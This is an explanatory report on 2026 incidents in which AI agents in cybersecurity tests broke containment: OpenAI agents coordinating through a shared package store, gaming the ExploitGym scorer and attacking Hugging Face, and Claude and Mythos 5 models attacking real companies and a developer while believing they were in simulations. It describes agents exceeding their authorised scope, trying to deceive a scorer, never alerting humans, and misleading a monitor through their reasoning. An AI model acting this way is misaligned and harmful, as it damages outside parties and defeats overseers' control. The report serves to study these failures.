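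The evidence comes mainly from two accounts published in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from their messages and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI's own technical report covers a longer period, starting earlier and ending later. The two accounts largely agree on the events but differ somewhat on why the agents attacked.

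### The test and its rules

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task names a target program and a vulnerability, a flaw the agent must use to retrieve a flag, which is a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work.

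Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. When agents needed to install software, they all fetched it from the same internal store, a program called Artifactory. It was not designed to keep its users from noticing one another.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and collaborate, and the model's earlier training had sometimes rewarded improvised contact between agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

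### From a note in May to an alert in July

Agents began leaving notes two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a message in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began to add their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
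| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the store, erasing the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials |
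| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and makes this public |

OpenAI staff saw some of the agents' activity long before the attack. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the weakness that had given agents administrator control, but incident-response leaders did not recognise how important the messages were. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) identifies several missed chances to spot the activity.

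By 19 July, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert that day about unusual activity there, not about the attack on Hugging Face. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Hugging Face had meanwhile reported its attacker to the police without knowing who it was. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. The companies realised that OpenAI's agents were the attacker on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised some that it had already replaced.

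By the end, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* described the incident as the most severe activity of its kind the company had found from its models.

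It is hard to say how much further the agents would have gone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but do not know what it was. The attack had already slowed considerably by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

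### Tasks that nobody could do

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw they name cannot be used to reach the flag. The developers included these tasks unintentionally, since it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. The agent that started the main message board had one of these tasks. The flaw in that task affected only output that the target program discarded, so exploiting it could not reveal the flag.

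OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Comparing the rates at which unsolved and solved tasks came up gives

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents looked for other routes because they were stuck, although an unsolved task may just be very difficult.

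ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit with the intended flaw. Only 198 tasks had not been solved by any model. If the estimate is right, models had obtained correct flags for at least 70 of these impossible targets by some other route, which would make the benchmark a doubtful measure of the skill it was meant to test.

OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. A persistent agent with days to work will eventually exhaust the permitted options, but a short time limit would stop it before it tried anything drastic. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident. An agent that correctly reported its task as broken would not have captured a flag.

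The agents searched because their tasks were impossible, but that does not explain what they were willing to do once they found something. Their instructions allowed only one route, even if it did not work.

### How the agents found one another

The agents discovered one another through a shared store that kept traces of the software each user had fetched. Agents looking for a way around their tasks noticed requests they had not made and inferred that others were working in parallel.

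The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. While exploring the store, it discovered that it could create folders there. Some hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible, it realised that it could use folder names to send messages to other agents. At about 23:00 on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Another group had started a board about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it, and its own board soon became much busier. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

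New arrivals often reacted with excitement, and one wrote, "We've found other agents!" Many of the first messages were questions and requests. Over the whole period, agents posted about 19,000 questions and requests, and about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas. They learned which agents had the same task, how much budget each had left and what each already knew, which meets the strong form of the learning claim.

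Unlike the Claude agents on Anthropic's server, which had assumed that strangers were saboteurs, the OpenAI agents assumed that strangers would help, and they were mostly right. But the Claude agents encountered strangers who had just overwritten their work, whereas strangers on the board were usually offering advice. The OpenAI agents also understood one another unusually well. Many of their messages look almost meaningless to an outsider, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could read them because they were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks.

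Still, the agents made mistakes about one another. PHASEONE10841 thought many agents had invented messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that they had followed its example.

The board also let agents study events that none could have understood alone, such as the occasional crashes that returned an agent's computing environment to an earlier state. After comparing reports, agents first blamed a shortage of memory, but they dropped that theory when others reported crashes without a shortage. Some then predicted, on far too little evidence, that the crashes would follow a regular schedule, and other agents quickly showed that this was wrong. Eventually one agent built an automatic log of the crashes.

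### Owners, vetoes and volunteers

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget joined the board. The older agent gave it a file of notes and asked it to carry on. The new agent soon began organising other agents' work, reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

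The agents developed rules for shared work. A project could have an owner, and other agents could call for a hold or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but only the owner was allowed to write to the file, so the teammate first checked what the group had done before. It then announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

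The rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky plan, received none and went ahead. Another found that someone had ignored its hold and overwritten its work. Much like the Claude agents, it suspected a reckless or malicious agent. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

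The most unusual projects depended on volunteers. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see how that answer is scored. But it could use the board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach other agents after it had finished. The volunteer gained nothing, and a mistake could make it fail its task. Other volunteers agreed to disable their own target programs to see whether easier versions would replace them, although they couldn't restore the originals if the experiment failed.

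Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they could no longer pass. One coordinator authorised an experiment only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath". Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it had no score to lose, argued that the result "saves hundreds", and asked it to keep its promise. The agent's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but Wijk and colleagues did not confirm this.

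Some volunteers did not come back. One announced it would test a way to force a reset and then went silent, and its record ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the others expressed growing concern and finally warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Agents still considered their own interests when asked to give them up. The agent that first proposed sending back information about scoring prepared its own experiment, but removed it minutes before submitting because it decided the experiment put its task at too much risk.

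The investigators think that even a very long-running agent could not have reached some of the board's results alone, but they warn that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goal. Nobody has run the same agents without a board for comparison. Misconduct could clearly begin without other agents. On 8 May, before agents had begun leaving notes for one another, an agent with a blocked spreadsheet task had tried to break through its internet restrictions alone. The board let agents share discoveries, continue their predecessors' unfinished work, and run experiments that no agent had a reason to run for itself.

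### A check that did not exist

The agents quickly solved their original problem by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them compute the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says they had a universal cheat within four hours.

The agents did not think the computed flag would be enough. They had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check an agent's transcript, the record of its work, to see whether it had used the specified flaw. They called an agent that had seen the computed flag "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks.

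As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so any of the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flag. Instead, the agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check. They tried to replace target programs with easier ones, learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and alter the records of their work. This effort led to the search of Hugging Face.

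The belief was false but understandable, because according to the instructions, other routes would fail. Submission was also final, so an agent could not test the rule by submitting the flag and trying again if that failed.

A simple model shows how much depended on this belief. Suppose an agent cares only about passing and already has the correct flag. It thinks there is a probability $q$ that the check exists, and a probability $s$ that more searching will find a way past it. If it submits now, its chance of passing is $1-q$. If it searches first, its chance is

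$$(1-q) + qs$$

Searching therefore adds $qs$ to the chance of passing. With $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.05$, that chance rises from 10% to 14.5%. An agent with budget left loses nothing by continuing, because it can still submit the flag at the end. If the agents had known that $q$ was zero, they would have seen nothing to gain from searching. The formula also leaves out damage to Hugging Face, so an agent that followed it would attack for even a tiny improvement in its chances.

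Because of the same false rule, a poisoned agent could volunteer to sacrifice its run, thinking it had almost no chance of passing, when it already knew a flag that would have earned a pass. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents expected the scorer to read their actions closely, yet they openly described their plans to cheat in their reasoning, which is part of the same transcript. The investigators are not sure why. Although the agents had learned a great deal about their surroundings, the belief that guided most of their work was wrong.

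### What they wanted from Hugging Face

The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, when PHASEONE10841 noticed that the site hosted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. It asked whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, an agent found and posted some that users had exposed online. Others spent that day trying to access private datasets. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data. After another agent reproduced this, hundreds left their projects to join in.

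The investigators used AI agents to examine the reasons for joining given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
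| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting a target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

The analysis classed about 60 of the 100 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more weight on the attempt to steal solutions. The evidence is consistent with both motives, since at least 86 agents must have shown an interest both in the scorer and in solutions or records. But Wijk and colleagues better explain why agents that could already compute their flags kept going. A stolen flag would have been no more useful to these agents than a computed one, while records of other attempts might have shown them how the scorer made its decisions.

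Many of the agents had no definite plan. One that later became a main coordinator of the attack hoped to find logs of earlier attempts at its own task, although another agent had already searched one collection and found none. The future coordinator also said that it had a large budget and could help the others.

Some agents also thought that Hugging Face might host the scorer or the target programs. The organiser with the large budget assigned agents to look for a connection to the targets, though it admitted that one was unlikely. They found none, and the organiser then seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its record ends soon afterwards. We would expect this if it wanted access to Hugging Face only because it might help with the test.

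### Knowing that the attack was out of scope

The investigators found that the agents often described their own conduct as unintended, and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

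When the attack escalated, 533 agents were active on the board. More than 90% of them joined, though some took part only briefly. A few held back. One recognised that another agent was uploading malicious material to Hugging Face and decided to stay away. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to for ethical reasons, though it kept using stolen access for other purposes.

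In one strange case of restraint, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for permission to see the data. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first obeyed. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that had posted the Hugging Face credentials and then opened the way into the company's servers, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

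Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly in a simulated business, where it refused to commit insurance fraud but proposed price-fixing. In both cases, the models had limits, but these did not correspond to how much harm an action would cause. The OpenAI agents' limits also show that they could recognise a boundary and keep to it, even while working on an impossible task.

No agent warned a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. One discovered evidence of a major breach, asked itself whether it could notify anyone, and answered, "No user." Another found a leaked private key and called for urgent containment, but addressed this to the message board.

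Agents seem to have treated the board as an authority. They asked it for permission, obeyed its vetoes and reported problems to it, although its members had no more right to authorise an attack than the agent asking. One agent noted that no hold prevented it from using some newly found credentials, and took this to mean it could explore what they gave access to.

### Whether the agents had a goal of their own

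OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could exploit a named flaw and told them to use nothing else, but they attacked Hugging Face. In July, before either investigation was complete, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called this a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing goals based on task success in unintended ways.

The claim about the agents' goal is harder to establish, because three possible goals usually lead to the same behaviour: capturing the flag as instructed, having a correct flag, and getting a pass from the scorer. Here the goals would lead to different behaviour, because the agents wrongly thought the scorer would reject a flag they had computed. An agent that wanted only to do the task as instructed would have stopped when it found the task impossible, and one that wanted only a correct flag would have stopped once it could compute one. These agents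 continued, as an agent that wanted a pass from the scorer would.

The best explanation is therefore that the agents were trying to get a pass, which is strong evidence of reward-seeking. They read about a scorer, worked out what it would accept and changed their approach to satisfy it, without any further training and against explicit instructions. They could not have learned this from the real scorer during the test, because it did not perform the check they were trying to pass. However, the instructions had mentioned failure, and the agents adapted to only one imagined scorer. A stronger test would give the same agents several different scorers and see whether their behaviour changed to suit each one.

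Helping peers is a better candidate for a goal that nobody assigned. It was a reason for only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack, but the investigators saw it often in the rest of the board's work. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. The investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

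It would not take much concern for others to produce the sacrifices. Suppose a volunteer thinks it has a chance $v$ of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chance of each of $N$ other agents by $d$. If it values another agent's pass at a fraction $w$ of its own, it should volunteer when

$$wNd > v$$

With $v = 0.02$, $N = 300$ and $d = 0.01$, the experiment gives the other agents three expected passes in total. The agent should volunteer if it values a peer's pass at more than 1/150 of its own. These numbers are invented, but they show why agents that believed they were poisoned were easy to recruit. Some concern for peers is still necessary, because an agent with $w = 0$ would not accept even a small loss to itself.

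Other explanations are possible. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and an agent may have treated a peer's request as an instruction. Some volunteers may have followed a habit of honouring commitments. Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI had not assigned these agents the aim of helping one another, and some pursued it even when it conflicted with their own task. That supports the claim about goals, though the goal was modest. The agents were helping each other pass a test, and nothing in the investigation shows that they wanted access to Hugging Face for any other purpose.

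The board is also the best candidate so far for what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, a goal that belongs to a group. The two warehouse robots did not meet that standard because each gained from handing over the parcel. On the board, some agents gave up their own chances of passing to advance a shared project, which continued after many of its members were gone. Treating the board as a group trying to defeat the scorer predicts this better than assuming each agent only wanted to pass. But most members also wanted a general cheat for their own use, so the group's goal was always close to their individual goals.

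### How far to trust the evidence

OpenAI and the investigators limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

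OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the published version, so some passages are paraphrased. The investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

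At first, they had records from fewer than 300 agents, which covered about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They later received a larger set and could trace 99 of 100 random messages from the board to an agent in it, which suggests that they were no longer missing many participants.

The bigger weakness is that people read only a small part of this material. Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The investigators gave most of the work to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents overlooked data and made up differences between datasets. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

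The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an analyst failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine testing. The investigators did not catch any analyst lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

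These problems affect some findings more than others. The board existed, Hugging Face detected the attack independently, and the messages in which agents issue vetoes or recruit volunteers can be read directly. The figures on motive are less certain because an AI classifier produced them from the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. A difference as large as 97 to 21 would probably remain even if many classifications were wrong, but the exact numbers may be inaccurate.

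Further experiments could help settle what goals the agents were pursuing. Researchers could tell the research model that no check exists and see whether it simply submits the flag, or give it a solvable task and see whether it still makes sacrifices for its peers. The investigators never had access to that model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated it, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access too.

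## Agents that misjudged whether they were in a test

The OpenAI agents knew they were taking a test but were wrong about how OpenAI would score it. Several of Anthropic's Claude models made a more basic mistake in 2026. During cybersecurity exercises, they broke into real organisations' systems, which they believed were part of the exercise. Situational awareness can help an agent misbehave unnoticed, but these agents did damage while misunderstanding their situation.

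### Knowing about a test and acting on it

A "sense of wider context" can mean at least four measurable things: knowing that one is an AI model, telling a test from real use, knowing what the test measures, and behaving differently because of this knowledge. An agent can have one without the others. *HarvestBench* (2026) describes a game in which models can pay to avoid running over animals. When the researchers told a Claude Sonnet model that the game was an evaluation, the share of animals it killed fell from 19% to 10%. When they added that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, the share fell below 1%, so the model had evidently not guessed this on its own.

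Researchers have mostly measured how well models can tell a test from real use. The Situational Awareness Dataset of 2024 has seven parts, one of which asks models to sort short passages into tests and real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark for this ability alone, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored nine leading models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts.

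Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models, 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a practical need or measured performance. Its score for the transcript was

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 if answer $k$ points to a test and 0 if not. Asking about tests may make a model suspicious of everything, but AUROC depends only on how the transcripts rank, so an equal rise in all the scores would not affect it.

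The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers beat its predecessors. However, some of what the models detect is irrelevant. Every model in one comparison rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which AI wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores.

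A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one while working. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real traffic. A model can also suspect a test without writing so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading a model's internal activity found such unwritten suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts.

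Suspecting a test can make a model act more safely or less safely. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks an examiner is watching, but it may also conclude that nobody can get hurt because its surroundings are fake. The Claude models that broke into real systems mostly reasoned in this second way.

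### Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for tests in which a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three incidents found by the end of July. A fourth turned up in August, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

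All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's computer to retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which another company had built, left them connected. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack.

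| Model | What it made of the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, then a real company | The model stopped its attack |

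Three of the four models strayed after they had problems with their assigned targets. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but the command to end the task did not work. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7 attacked the right target about 1,800 times without finding the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the target. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account.

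Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. It had read that staff at the fictional company would install a package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. After a long search for an email address it could register with, it published a malicious package under that name. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new software. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the database of the company that owned the system.

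Opus 4.7 made a different mistake from the others, because it knew its target was real. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model about its situation. The model said the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had authorisation in 75%. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that it had no authorisation. They also replayed the run with small changes. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%. Most of the remaining activity was only reading.

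### How Mythos 5 explained away the evidence

Mythos 5 saw many signs that it was on the real internet, including genuine security certificates, working commercial websites and a bot check that, it wrote, "smells like the REAL internet". It noted that publishing its package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. When security companies' scanners installed the package, it took the scanners for scripted actors.

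To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret this evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the model, which classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% against 31%, during a long stretch when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

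These gaps overstate the bias, because the fresh copies had not spent hours in an exercise that really was partly simulated. A model that trusts its briefing should discount some evidence. Suppose the briefing makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each new clue is three times as likely to appear on the real internet. After $n$ independent clues, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} = \frac{3^n}{99}$$

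After four clues, a simulation is still slightly more likely than the real internet, but after five, the real internet is about 2.5 times as likely as a simulation. The clues Mythos 5 saw were not all independent, so it might reasonably have needed more than five. But it took more than 1,800 actions, and its doubts that it was in a simulation shrank as the evidence against one grew. Soon after it committed to the plan, it admitted in up to 88% of its answers to Anthropic's questions that it might affect real systems, but by the time it published the package, it admitted this in almost none of them.

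### Why Anthropic judged this misaligned

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models' false belief was "arguably" reasonable. By September it had changed its mind. It now thought the models had favoured whatever conclusion let them continue and had pursued the task recklessly.

The case that Mythos 5 acted recklessly does not depend on whether it believed the internet was real. Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. In another test, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing.

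Even the lower figure is a poor excuse. If there is a probability $p$ that the target is real, success in a simulation is worth $B$, and attacking a real target does harm $H$, the attack is worthwhile only when

$$\frac{H}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At 5%, the harm would have to be less than 19 times the value of success, and at 1%, less than 99 times. Success meant one answer in a test, while the harm was malicious software on strangers' computers.

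The model stopped in some conditions. When an added line stated that the server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated route. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue.

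In all four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no goal beyond the assigned task. It is less sure that Mythos 5 faithfully reported its beliefs. The model normally admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic said that its operators would not read the answer. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also detected signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where it called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic treats the tools' findings as weak evidence because their output is sometimes fabricated.

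A model that reasons openly can still mislead the people overseeing it. Anthropic ran the transcript through one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews what models have done. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

### Mythos 5 in the British test

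The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident with Mythos 5 in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models in two simulated company networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

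In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an unrelated open-source project. It invented several people to vouch for the code and put pressure on the maintainer, who refused to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had reasoned that the site hosting the project was "genuinely real", but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Unlike the models in Anthropic's four incidents, it tried to hide what it was doing, at least from the people it was attacking.

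Agents also cooperated across runs that AISI had meant to keep separate. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and left an account and instructions for them to use. Later agents found and used these. Anderson thinks agents would probably find such traces only if they were already exploring ways to cheat, which may have made them more willing to join in. The worst attack came from a single agent, so it did not depend on this help. But a ready-made account could matter a great deal, because in AISI's later simulations Mythos 5 sometimes held back only after failing to create an account.

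In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much evidence it would take to stop the attack. They rewound the run to just before the agent submitted its code, inserted up to 16 statements into the summary that stood in for its earlier work, and let the agent continue in a simulation. The statements indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

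With about four of these statements in the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. AISI's result looks worse than Anthropic's, where one plain statement stopped the agent from using its original route. One likely reason is that AISI's statements were in a summary of past work, while Anthropic's was in the latest message. AISI's agent had also gone further with its plan.

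The model often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. In 90% of answers it pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that no proper exercise would let it attack a real outsider, so the maintainer could not be one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in question. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was fake. If the model were merely bad at weighing evidence, it should sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

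AISI then ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in no more than 8% each. These figures are hard to interpret because models may act differently when they suspect a scenario isn't real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. The newest Claude models almost never attacked, but they may have behaved well because they suspected an alignment test. They suspected one much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs.

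### What a false picture can do

These incidents complicate the learning claim. The agents learned a lot about their surroundings, including how to get past registration checks and which strangers' software would run their code. But they misjudged whether those strangers were real, and everything else they had learned made that error more harmful. The OpenAI agents' false belief about scoring had a similar effect. Keeping an agent ignorant of its context therefore does not guarantee safety.

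Mistaking the real world for a simulation is the more dangerous error because it can hurt people, while the opposite mistake only wastes some effort on caution. Models that excused price-fixing in Vending-Bench as part of a simulation were correct that they were in one. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in artificial settings inclines models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, and they can carry this assumption into ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported signs of it in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

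The incidents support the claim that models seek access to outsiders' systems as a means, but not the claim that they seek it as a goal. Each model was pursuing the flag it had been sent to find, and access was a step towards it. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added option to end a broken task without penalty, and the model took that option every time within four turns of finding its target dead. A model seeking access for its own sake would have had less reason to stop.

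### Whether the fault lay with the testers or the model

Some security specialists put the blame mainly on the testers. Willison (2026) found the British attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled safety filters. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar treated OpenAI's incident as mainly a failure of containment and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in bounds.

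A false briefing cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's runs, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had not cut off the internet or meant to. AISI made other mistakes. It never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the challenge had no solution within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

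Models also respond differently to the same false briefing. When Anthropic gave other models the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. The briefing was the same for all of them, so it cannot account for the difference. The evidence is limited, because each model took a single turn in the middle of another's work, and Opus 5 almost never declined when Anthropic repeated the test with the research model's transcript.

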